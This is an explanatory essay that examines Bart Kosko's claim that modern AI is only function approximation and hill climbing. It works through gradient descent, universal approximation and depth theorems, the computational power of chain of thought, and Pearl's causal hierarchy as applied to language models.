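# Is modern AI only function approximation and hill climbing on faster computers?

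## What exactly is being claimed?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives the rule for a task from examples, instead of an engineer writing the rule. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems are built with it, and experts disagree about what those systems amount to. Bart Kosko, a professor of electrical engineering and law at the University of Southern California and a long-time researcher on neural networks, gave one of the shortest sceptical answers. When the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, Kosko (2015) replied in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* that machines don't think.

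The essay reads as a single argument, but it contains at least five claims:

1. Machines approximate functions. They turn inputs into outputs, as a pocket calculator turns 9 into 3 when someone presses the square-root key. A network that turns a photograph into 1 if your face is in it, and into 0 otherwise, does the same kind of thing with far more arithmetic.
2. They learn by hill climbing. Training makes many small changes, each of which raises the probability that the model gives to its data, until no small change helps any more.
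3. The advance came from faster computers. Kosko credits the doubling of circuit density every two years or so, and no fundamentally new algorithm.
4. More speed will bring the recognition of richer patterns, but no thinking and no takeover of the world. The algorithms, he points out, consist mainly of additions and multiplications.
5. Tomorrow's machines will look a lot like today's. Kosko calls this a good bet, which is weaker than a prediction.

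These claims are logically independent. The first describes what a machine computes, which is a function, but not how anyone found that function. Engineers programmed the calculator's functions by hand, without hill climbing. Hill climbing is also compatible with any history of progress. For example, a researcher who designs a network that learns twice as much from the same data has made an advance without a faster computer. Hardware might have accounted for all the progress up to 2015, and somebody might still have invented a fundamentally new algorithm in 2016. Even the fourth claim contains two claims, and one could be true without the other, since a machine could do a great deal of damage without thinking.

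Some people accept some of the claims and reject others. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. He concluded that little had changed in 33 years "on the macro level" and that, if the pattern held, the networks of 2055 would be basically the same, only bigger, a view close to Kosko's. But when he applied techniques from later research to the same small set of training images, the network's mistakes on 2,007 test images fell from 82 to 32. Training took almost four times as long, but most of the gain came from better methods. He also expected the giant network of 2055 to carry out whatever task a person asked of it in English, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will remain mere pattern recognition.

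Others have made parts of Kosko's case. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, called deep learning's achievements "just curve fitting" in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong described language models as kernel smoothers, statistical tools that estimate an unknown value by averaging the known values near it. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter* (2015), dated the learning algorithms to the 1980s, when computers could simulate only a few hundred model neurons. Kosko kept to his description after ChatGPT appeared. He called language models a "black box" that uses an old-fashioned neural network, according to *AI & Neural Learning* (2023), the radio show Coast to Coast AM's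 summary of its interview with him.

### Models, loss and gradient descent

In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. For example, a model might predict the price of a flat as *a* times its floor area plus *b*. The parameters are *a* and *b*, and each choice of them gives a different straight line. Training means finding parameter values that make the predictions good.

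A neural network is a model with a much more flexible shape, made of layers of simple units loosely inspired by neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own parameters, usually called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. It rests on the idea that one can build complex functions efficiently out of simple parts, as LeCun (2019) put it in *Deep Learning Hardware*. In a network for images, the first layers might come to detect edges, and later layers might combine edges into faces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science of general-purpose AI, explains that these features arise in training and that nobody programs them.

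The networks differ enormously in size. The 1989 network had about 9,760 parameters. Kosko wrote in 2015 of "hundreds or thousands" of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a language model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time.

Improving a model requires a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss. For a model that predicts the prices of flats, the loss could be the squared difference between the predicted price and the real one, averaged over all the flats in the data. Training lowers the loss, which is the same as climbing a hill on which better models are higher up.

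The usual way down is gradient descent, and a model with one parameter is enough to show how it works. Call the parameter *w* and let the loss be (*w* − 3)². Anyone can see that the best value is 3. The algorithm has no such overview and uses only the slope of the loss at the current value of *w*, which is 2(*w* − 3). It then applies one rule over and over:

new *w* = old *w* − step size × slope

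If *w* starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the slope is −6, so *w* moves to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so *w* moves to 1.08. Over these two steps, the loss falls from 9 to 5.76 and then to about 3.69. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so the steps get shorter, and after twenty of them *w* is about 2.97. With a step size of 1, *w* alternates between 0 and 6 forever. With any larger step size, it moves further from 3 at every step.

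A real network has thousands or billions of parameters, each with its own slope, and gradient descent changes all of them at once. The hard part is computing the slopes. One could nudge each parameter in turn, run the network again and see how the loss changes, but for the little network of 1989 that would take 9,760 extra runs for every correction. Backpropagation computes every slope in one backward pass. It starts from the loss and works back through the layers. At each layer it computes how the loss depends on that layer's parameters and on the numbers that came in from the layer before. It uses the second result for the next layer back, so it never repeats a calculation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the language model GPT-3, estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards. This ratio does not grow with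 the number of parameters.

Engineers also usually estimate the slopes from a few examples, make a correction, and go on to the next few, instead of using the whole dataset for each correction. Karpathy trained his replica on 7,291 images, one at a time, 23 times over, making 167,693 small corrections.

Hill climbing lowers the loss on the training examples, but the goal is generalization, which means good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Lowering the training loss doesn't always improve generalization. When Karpathy gave his replica a modern loss function, it made no mistakes on the digits it had trained on but 87 on the test digits, slightly more than before.

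After training, a network's parameters normally stay fixed. When a user gives it an input, the network only runs a forward pass, which engineers call inference. Hill climbing therefore describes how the network was made, and we cannot determine from the training rule what the finished network does when someone uses it.

### Language models and what it costs to train them

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the text, and running again on the longer text. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023) described ChatGPT's basic task as producing a "reasonable continuation" of whatever text it has so far. Most current models use a network design called the transformer. Its central part, attention, determines which earlier tokens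 matter most for the current one.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. DeepSeek pretrained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Lowering the total loss raises the probability of the whole text under the model, so Kosko's "hill of probability" fits this stage literally.

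Post-training comes next. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which is more training on chosen examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL the model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training changes the parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely. For mathematics or programming, the score can come from an automatic check of the answer. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its engineers trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then RL, and then trained one model to match the specialists' outputs.

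Reinforcement learning does not fully fit the description of a machine fitting a curve to given data, because much of the data now comes from the model's own attempts. This matters more than it did a few years ago because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Much of that extra computation goes into chains of thought, intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers.

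Researchers measure the cost of training in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions and multiplications. The standard estimate, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses, is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of active parameters and *T* the number of tokens. The six is easy to account for. In the forward pass each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations, and the backward pass adds about four. RL costs more per token, because the model first has to generate its attempt and a reference model then has to evaluate it, each with a forward pass of its own, before the ordinary training step begins.

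For DeepSeek's largest model, the formula gives about 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining. This figure is rough because the formula leaves out part of the computation in attention. A similar count for the 1989 digit reader gives roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the language model took about 150 trillion times as much computation. Faster chips account for only part of this increase. The original digit reader took three days to train on a workstation, and Karpathy's replica took 90 seconds on a laptop, a speed-up of about 3,000. Developers have also bought many more chips and run them for longer. Pretraining a leading model now takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. "More computation" therefore describes the change better than "faster computers".

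### Three senses of "new"

Kosko's title contrasts old algorithms with faster computers, and much of the disagreement is about what would count as new. One possibility is a new algorithm, meaning a procedure nobody had before. Another is a new combination or scale, where engineers put known procedures together in an unfamiliar way or run them with far more data, parameters and compute. A third is a new ability, meaning something no earlier machine could do, regardless of how the latest one does it.

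DeepSeek's model shows how far the answers can diverge for the same system. It is still a transformer, and its engineers train it with backpropagation and a long series of small steps. But they used a recent optimizer called Muon (an optimizer is the rule that turns slopes into parameter changes), and they redesigned attention so that the model keeps a compressed record of earlier text. Whether Muon is a new algorithm or a variant of gradient descent depends on how finely one sorts algorithms. Kosko denies only "fundamentally" new algorithms and allows for clever tweaks, so Muon doesn't necessarily contradict him.

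The combination of parts is plainly new, and it has measurable effects. When processing a million tokens of text, the model uses 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and 10% as much memory for earlier text. Faster chips did not contribute to these savings. Only tests of what the model can do with the text can show whether handling a million tokens at once is a new ability or just more of an old one, because a list of the parts can't settle that.

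Kosko's evidence is almost entirely about when the algorithms first appeared and how little they have changed. To conclude from this that machines will neither think nor take over, he also needs to show that running old algorithms on a larger scale cannot produce new kinds of abilities. He never argues for this at any length, and he grants that the same algorithms will recognise ever richer patterns as computers get faster.

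## What does it mean to say that a machine approximates a function?

A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. It doesn't need a formula, so the rule in Kosko's face example is a function even though nobody knows how to write it down. Function approximation means finding a rule that comes close to a target like this one from examples alone. Strictly speaking, Kosko's network approximates the probability that your face is in the picture rather than a yes-or-no answer, much as a language model approximates the probabilities of the next token.

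The common claim that a neural network can approximate any function is based on a theorem that guarantees less than it seems to.

### The universal approximation theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the input and the output. Each unit adds a constant to its weighted sum and passes the result through a function σ that approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very positive ones. Functions with this property are called sigmoidal. The network then adds up what its *N* units produce, with a weight for each:

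*G*(*x*) = Σ *a*ⱼ σ(*w*ⱼ·*x* + *b*ⱼ), summed over the units *j* = 1, …, *N*

Cybenko's theorem applies to any continuous function *f* of *n* inputs, each between 0 and 1. For any continuous sigmoidal σ and any tolerance ε above zero, there is a number of units *N* and a set of parameter values for which *G*(*x*) differs from *f*(*x*) by less than ε at every point *x*. The tolerance is set first, and the network can then be as large as needed to meet it.

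*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved a slightly more general version. In this version, σ may jump, as long as it never decreases and rises from 0 to 1, and the inputs may come from any closed and bounded region. Hornik (1991) then showed that σ doesn't need this shape and can be any continuous, bounded function that isn't constant.

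Face recognition doesn't quite fit the theorem, because its correct answer jumps from 0 to 1 and a continuous network has to pass through the values in between. Cybenko dealt with this case separately. The network will always get some inputs near the boundary wrong, but a large enough network can make their share as small as anyone likes.

It is easy to see why the theorem holds for a single input. A unit with a very large weight is almost a step. For example, σ(1000(*x* − 0.3)) is close to 0 when *x* is below 0.3 and close to 1 when it is above. Subtracting a similar step at 0.4 leaves a bump with height 1 between 0.3 and 0.4 and height 0 everywhere else. The output weights set the height of each bump, and a row of bumps makes a bar chart. Ten bumps can approximate *x*² between 0 and 1 if each is 0.1 wide and as high as the curve at the bump's midpoint, with the outermost steps just outside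 the interval. The error is largest at the right-hand end, where the last bar has height 0.9025 and the curve reaches 1. Twenty units, two for each bump, therefore keep the error below 0.1, and two hundred keep it below 0.01. Eldan and Shamir (2015) point out in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* that the number of steps grows in proportion to the steepness of the curve and the length of the interval, and in inverse proportion to the tolerance.

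With two inputs, a unit still responds to one weighted sum, so its step runs along a straight line across the whole plane. The difference between two parallel steps is a long wall of height 1. When two such walls cross, their sum is 2 at the crossing and at most 1 elsewhere, so a unit in a second hidden layer that switches on above 1.5 picks out the crossing.

A single hidden layer can use waves instead. A cosine wave running in one direction depends on only one weighted sum, so a row of bumps can imitate it. By a classical result, waves in enough directions can add up to any continuous function. Cybenko's own proof is indirect. He assumed that such a network could not approximate some continuous function and derived a contradiction.

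### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no useful limit on the size of the network. A bar chart with ten intervals per input needs ten bars for one input, a hundred for two, and 10²⁵⁶ for 256. Mathematicians call this rapid growth the curse of dimensionality, and it led Cybenko to suspect that the great majority of problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the parameters. Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure of such networks in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Those three causes cover most of what can go wrong. Gradient descent might end up far from the parameters that the theorem guarantees exist, and neither proof rules this out.

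The proofs start from a function whose value is fixed everywhere in the region, while training starts from a finite list of examples. A perfect fit to those examples can mean little. Another theorem in the paper by Hornik and colleagues shows that *n* hidden units can exactly match any values assigned to *n* distinct points. Two networks can therefore agree on every training example and disagree almost everywhere else. The proofs guarantee nothing outside the region. For example, the bar chart for *x*² gives an output of 0 at *x* = 2, where the right answer is 4, because all of its bumps lie between 0 and 1.

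Hornik and colleagues thought their result showed that the early successes of neural networks were "not just flukes". This seems to give the result too much credit. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, so universality doesn't set neural networks apart. To explain their success better, we need to know why networks of a practical size come close to the functions people care about.

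### What extra layers add

Depth is part of the explanation. A network with many layers applies functions to the results of other functions, so it can produce complicated behaviour with very few units.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses a simple example to show that a deep network can need far fewer units than a shallow one. The example is a function that doubles numbers up to one half and, above one half, returns twice the distance to 1. Its graph between 0 and 1 is a single triangular peak, and three ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, are enough to compute it. The function is applied repeatedly, with each output becoming the next input, so 0.3 gives 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. The first application runs through all the values from 0 to 1 twice, once on each side of the peak, so the second application produces two peaks. Each further application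 doubles the number of peaks. Twenty copies in a row use 60 units and produce 524,288 peaks. A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can only add up its units' outputs, and each unit contributes at most one kink to the graph, so it would need more than a million units to draw the same sawtooth exactly.

Telgarsky's general theorem also covers approximate copies and networks with several layers. For every whole number *k*, there is a function that a network with 2*k*³ + 8 layers and 3*k*³ + 12 units computes exactly, while every ReLU network with at most *k* layers and at most 2*ᵏ* units has an average error of at least 1/64. For *k* = 30, the deep network has about 81,000 units, while a network with 30 layers or fewer needs more than a billion to get its average error below 1/64. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, what a network can do therefore depends on how its parameters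 are arranged across layers as well as on how many it has.

Depth also helps with more ordinary functions than sawtooths with half a million peaks. Eldan and Shamir constructed a function that depends, approximately, only on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with a width that grows as a power of the number of coordinates. The first layer squares each coordinate, the sum of the squares gives the squared distance, and the second layer applies a function of that one number. With only one hidden layer, the width has to grow exponentially with the number of coordinates to bring the error below a fixed amount. The theorem's constants are unspecified, so it doesn't determine how many coordinates it takes before the difference becomes large.

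To multiply 64 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the 32 results in pairs, and so on, finishing after six rounds. *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (2017) found that polynomials of this kind are exponentially easier to approximate with deep networks than with shallow ones. It also gives evidence that, with *k* hidden layers, the number of units needed grows exponentially with the *k*-th root of the number of inputs. For 64 inputs, the exponent would be proportional to 8 with two hidden layers, instead of 64 with one.

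All these results are about which functions a network can represent. They don't show that training will find the right parameters, or that every function benefits from depth.

### Could the network be a stored table?

Another way to compute a function is to store the answer for every possible input and look it up. We can tell from simple arithmetic that a trained network cannot be a table like this.

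The 1989 digit reader took images of 16 by 16 pixels in shades of grey. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2²⁵⁶ possible images, or about 10⁷⁷. The digit reader had fewer than 10,000 parameters and was trained on even fewer images.

Training text also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Even if every ten-token stretch in DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens of training text were different, the text would contain only about one in 3 × 10³³ of the sequences possible with GPT-2's vocabulary.

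Most of these sequences are gibberish, and it wouldn't matter if a model got them wrong. But a table of only the sensible ones would still grow too large as the sequences got longer. If only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would be ten billion sensible sequences of ten tokens, which would fit on a disk, but 10⁵⁰ sequences of fifty tokens, which would not. People routinely give these models thousands of tokens at once.

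A network must therefore calculate most of its answers from parts that many inputs share. As a result, a network of limited size can't represent every function that a table can. Telgarsky also proved a theorem about a fixed network design and a set of data points labeled 0 or 1 by coin toss. If there are enough points relative to the numbers of parameters and layers, it is very likely that every possible setting of the parameters gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. When a network much smaller than the table does well on new images, the target must have some regularity that a compact rule can capture, at least approximately.

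The calculation doesn't rule out that a network memorises some of its training examples and interpolates between them, which is roughly what DeLong means by a kernel smoother. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to tell whether they do this or something more structured, because they can't tell by counting inputs.

### How much does the word "only" exclude?

Kosko argues that because machines approximate functions, they don't think. This assumes, without stating it, that they only approximate functions, as if computing a function ruled out doing anything else.

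Any device that turns inputs into outputs, such as a thermostat or a chess program, computes a function. If the device has a memory, we can count everything it has received so far as part of its input, and if it behaves randomly, the function returns probabilities. In this sense, a person who answers questions also computes a function. The input is a lifetime of experience plus the latest question, and the output is a probability for each possible answer. Since brains compute functions just as calculators do, the fact that a machine computes one isn't by itself a reason to deny that it thinks.

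Devices compute different functions, and some functions are much harder to approximate than others. The square root function takes a single number, and a person can check the answer with one multiplication. The function from a question in English to a good answer has to cover anything someone might ask. A machine that approximates it well has to do arithmetic when the question is about arithmetic and keep track of the characters when the question is about a novel.

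Two machines may compute the same function by different procedures. One can multiply by looking up products in a table, another by working digit by digit and carrying. Both give the same answers for numbers the table covers, but only the second procedure works on longer numbers without new entries. Training a machine to compute a function doesn't determine its procedure. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram trained small networks of about a hundred parameters to compute one function, and different random choices led to different networks. The philosopher Ned Block argued that intelligence depends on the procedure, so a machine answering from a giant table would lack it however good its answers were.

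Kosko writes that the procedure involves "no more thinking than calculating some sums and then picking the biggest sum". This is accurate about the individual operations, but it has the same weakness as the argument from functions. A conventional computer consists of gates that compute AND, OR and NOT, and nobody can tell from a description of the gates whether it is running a spreadsheet or a flight simulator. What the whole machine can do depends on how many operations there are and how they are connected. For a language model, it also depends on whether its output is fed back to it as input.

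### What changes when a model reads its own output

A face recogniser runs once and returns a number, while a language model runs again on the longer text after every token it writes. If *f* is the function that a single run computes, each step turns a text *x* into *x* followed by *f*(*x*). The whole process from prompt to final answer is still a function, but it can be one that the model could not compute in a single run.

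The reason is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, so a longer input means more work per layer but no additional steps in sequence. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A threshold gate checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. The proof's main assumption is that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, this means a small multiple of 20 bits, enough to keep track of positions in the text.

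One problem this may exclude is working out where five cups in a row end up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person can go through the list and update the arrangement after every instruction. With enough helpers, people can instead combine the instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,024 instructions take ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, while the number of layers doesn't. Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it.

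Merrill and Sabharwal limit their result to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a real transformer may handle short lists of instructions without difficulty. The claims that transformers can't solve particular problems depend on unproved conjectures like the one about the cups. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output.

That case is the subject of Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They asked what a transformer can compute if it may write a certain number of intermediate tokens before it answers, and found that the number makes a great difference:

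| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of internal states, such as tracking the cups |
| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most a power of *n* |

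Very short chains of thought may therefore help little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem where a logarithmic number of steps helps. The last row holds because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by generating one token for each step of the machine. The text serves as the machine's memory, and attention finds the earlier token that contains the information needed at each step.

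The constructions behind the last two rows use a somewhat idealised transformer. Each attention head divides its attention equally among only the tokens it selects, a token can't attend to itself, and the network can rescale selected parts of its internal numbers, whereas a standard design rescales all of them together.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion under different assumptions. Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. With fixed precision, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. The cup problem has been proven to lie outside AC⁰, so this limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. But with *T* intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve anything that a circuit of *T* ordinary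 logic gates can, because it can write down the result of one gate at a time. The paper assumes that the network may become slightly wider as the input gets longer and may use different parameters for each length.

They also trained transformers on four kinds of problem, with and without a chain of thought. The first, adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after a division, is easy to do in parallel, and theory predicts that a shallow transformer can do it without intermediate steps. The other three were rearrangements like those of the cups, repeated squaring, and evaluating logic circuits. On these, models without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while models that wrote out the steps succeeded with only a few layers.

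This fits an observation that puzzled earlier researchers. Asking a model to reason step by step helps even when the worked examples in the prompt contain mistakes. If the benefit came only from the information in the examples, faulty ones should not help much. But extra tokens give the model extra steps of computation even when the examples are wrong.

Theorists have kept refining these results. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reviews work that expresses the limits in logic. For example, any yes-or-no question that a log-precision transformer can answer in one run can be written as a fixed logical formula using "for all", "there is" and "for most". More recent papers address narrower questions. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), for instance, examines when a transformer can do without its chain of thought.

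Like the 1989 theorem, the results about chains of thought prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Li and colleagues' experiments are some evidence that it can, at least for small problems with plenty of artificial training data. Chains of thought are also limited in practice, because every intermediate token requires another run of the network and a real model can read only so much text at once. For a problem that needs *n*³ steps, an input of a thousand tokens would require a billion runs.

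Kosko wrote about networks that answer after a single run, and a fixed number of layers limits what these can compute. A model with a long chain of thought still approximates a function, but so does any program on a conventional computer, and in principle the model can solve every problem that such programs can solve in polynomial time. In practice, its limits depend on what it learns in training and how much computation its users can afford.

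## Is there more in a trained network than a fitted curve?

Judea Pearl's claim that deep learning is curve fitting rests on a precise argument about which questions data can answer, so it applies to any network, however large. To assess the claim, we need to examine that argument, what today's training data contain, and what researchers have found inside trained networks.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

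*The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, or what seeing one thing tells us about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The next level is intervention, or what happens if we change something, such as doubling a price. Sales records alone can't answer this, because the price may have been high in the past for some other reason, and customers may react differently when we raise it ourselves. The highest level is counterfactuals, or what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether my headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

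Each level has its own notation. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of *y* given that we see *x*, while P(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of *y* if we make *x* happen. A counterfactual probability, P(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), is the probability that *y* would have happened if we had made *x* happen, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

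If officials made the drug compulsory for all 10,000 patients, only the 2,500 resistant ones would survive, or 25%. If nobody took it, 40% would. In the hospital's records, however, doctors treat 2,900 patients and 2,150 of these survive, or 74%, compared with 32% of the untreated. The treated patients did better because most of them were resistant to begin with. A network trained on these records of treatment and survival would correctly learn the figures of 74% and 32%, but anyone who used them to decide whether to make the drug compulsory would cause more deaths, and collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't prevent this.

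A randomized trial would reveal the 25% and 40% survival rates, but it wouldn't answer the counterfactual question of whether the drug would have saved a patient who died without it. In the example, it would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died. No trial can measure that share, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. The trial's results would also fit a drug that saves nobody who would otherwise die, or one that saves a quarter of all patients and kills the 40% who would have lived without it.

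The main theorem in the paper by Bareinboim and colleagues shows that data from one level almost never determine the answers at a higher level, meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible causal mechanisms.

To get from a lower level to a higher one, we have to add assumptions about what causes what. Suppose we know that, apart from chance, the doctors go only by blood pressure. We can then look at the treated patients in each blood pressure group separately. All those with high blood pressure survive, and 1.64% of the rest do. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of all patients, so compulsory treatment would lead to a survival rate of

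0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25

This is the right answer, and we got it from hospital records without a trial. The extra information came from our assumption about the doctors. Pearl calls a set of such assumptions a causal model, and he thinks machines need one. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018), he concluded that purely statistical systems can't be the basis for human-level AI.

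Pearl argued that a system that optimizes some property of the observed data, without reference to anything outside them, stays at the level of association whatever objective it is given. He was replying to the objection that deep learning is more than curve fitting because engineers check whether the network generalizes. He also mentions that the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche used the term "function-fitting" for this kind of work. Its opposite is model-based AI, in which a program represents how something works and reasons from that representation. For example, a fitted function might predict a car's speed very accurately from the position of the accelerator pedal, but it would be useless for predicting the speed with the handbrake on. A model of the engine, wheels and brakes would cover that case too. The two approaches can be combined. The Go program AlphaGo used networks to suggest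 moves and a search based on the rules of the game to work out their consequences.

In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), Pearl argued for combining data fitting with interpretation, and gave the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. The early data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to act on them quickly, so they relied on existing models of how epidemics spread.

The mathematics here is sound, but it applies to human statisticians as much as to neural networks. It limits what anyone can infer from a certain kind of data. Whether that limit applies to a particular AI system depends on what the system was trained on.

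### What language models learn from text

Pearl changed his mind about part of this after ChatGPT appeared. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said he had overlooked the possibility that "the text in the training database would itself contain causal information". For instance, a medical article may report the result of a trial, which is information about an intervention. It may also discuss whether a patient would have survived with a different treatment.

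Pearl had tried one of his own examples on ChatGPT. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner be alive if the first rifleman had not fired? The program first digressed into topics such as the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still be dead, because the second rifleman would have fired on the same signal. Pearl gave this answer an A+. He told Mackenzie that the restrictions of the ladder, his name for the three levels, "do not hold anymore" for systems trained on text.

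More accurately, the theorem still holds, but text isn't purely observational data. Pearl made this point in a later interview with Peterman, in *Turing Award Winner*, saying that language models don't violate the ladder because they learn from authors who have already interpreted the data.

Pearl still had reservations, telling Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, so a user who went from the firing squad to a question about vaccinations with the same causal structure would have to start prompting from scratch. The claim is testable, but Pearl supported it with a conversation rather than an experiment, and it was about a chatbot from early 2023.

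Pearl placed reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program intervenes when it makes a move, and it can learn which of the moves it has tried work better. But according to Pearl, it can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried, or about the effect of combining two interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues instead list reinforcement learning as an example of the second level. Pearl's restriction is right for a program that keeps a separate score for every move, but it seems too strong for a neural network, which uses the same parameters for all moves and therefore also gives estimates for untried ones. These estimates aren't guaranteed to be right, but they can be if the new move resembles the old ones in the ways that matter.

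The online essay *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues more generally that a sufficiently powerful learner should be able to learn about causes from records of what people did and what happened as a result, from its own actions, or from written descriptions of causality. But a reader commented under the essay that ordinary health data may be enough to predict the effects of smoking on Earth but of little use for predicting its effects on the International Space Station, where nobody smokes.

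Pearl proposed a harder test to Peterman, in which a language model would get raw data about patients and some experiments to run, but no articles. He thinks it would fail, whereas a baby finds out which toys make a noise by playing with them. The test would show whether a system can discover causes by itself, but it is demanding, since human scientists also depend on what others have written. Pearl acknowledged that with raw data, language models would be "in the same difficulty as you are". He was still discussing why they won't lead to general AI in his interview with Harris (2026), *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*.

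Pearl told Peterman it is "a mystery" how the models use all this text. They could be retrieving and blending passages that resemble the question, or they could have learned a procedure that works for many questions.

### Is a network just a comparison with its training examples?

In 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published a mathematical result that seems to support blending. He showed that any model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, a method that stores its training examples and answers by comparing each new input with them.

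The proof follows what happens to the model's output for some input *x* during training. Each correction for the training examples also changes the output for *x*, because both depend on the same parameters. The output changes a lot if the parameters that matter for *x* are also the ones that matter for the examples, and hardly at all if they are different ones. To measure the overlap between *x* and an example *x*ᵢ, Domingos multiplied the slopes of the two outputs for each parameter and added up the products. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

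*f*(*x*) ≈ *f*₀(*x*) + Σ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), summed over the training examples

Here *f*₀(*x*) is the output before training, *K* is the overlap accumulated during training, and *a*ᵢ reflects how wrong the model was about example *i* as it trained. The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps.

Domingos's conclusion that deep networks essentially memorize their training data doesn't follow, as we can see from a model with one parameter, *f*(*x*) = *wx*. Suppose *w* starts at 0 and the only training example is that an input of 2 should give 6. Training raises *w* to 3, so the model outputs 15 for an input of 5. In Domingos's terms, that output is the example's weight, 1.5, times the overlap between 5 and 2, which is 5 × 2 = 10. Multiplying by three and comparing with a stored example are both correct descriptions of the same function.

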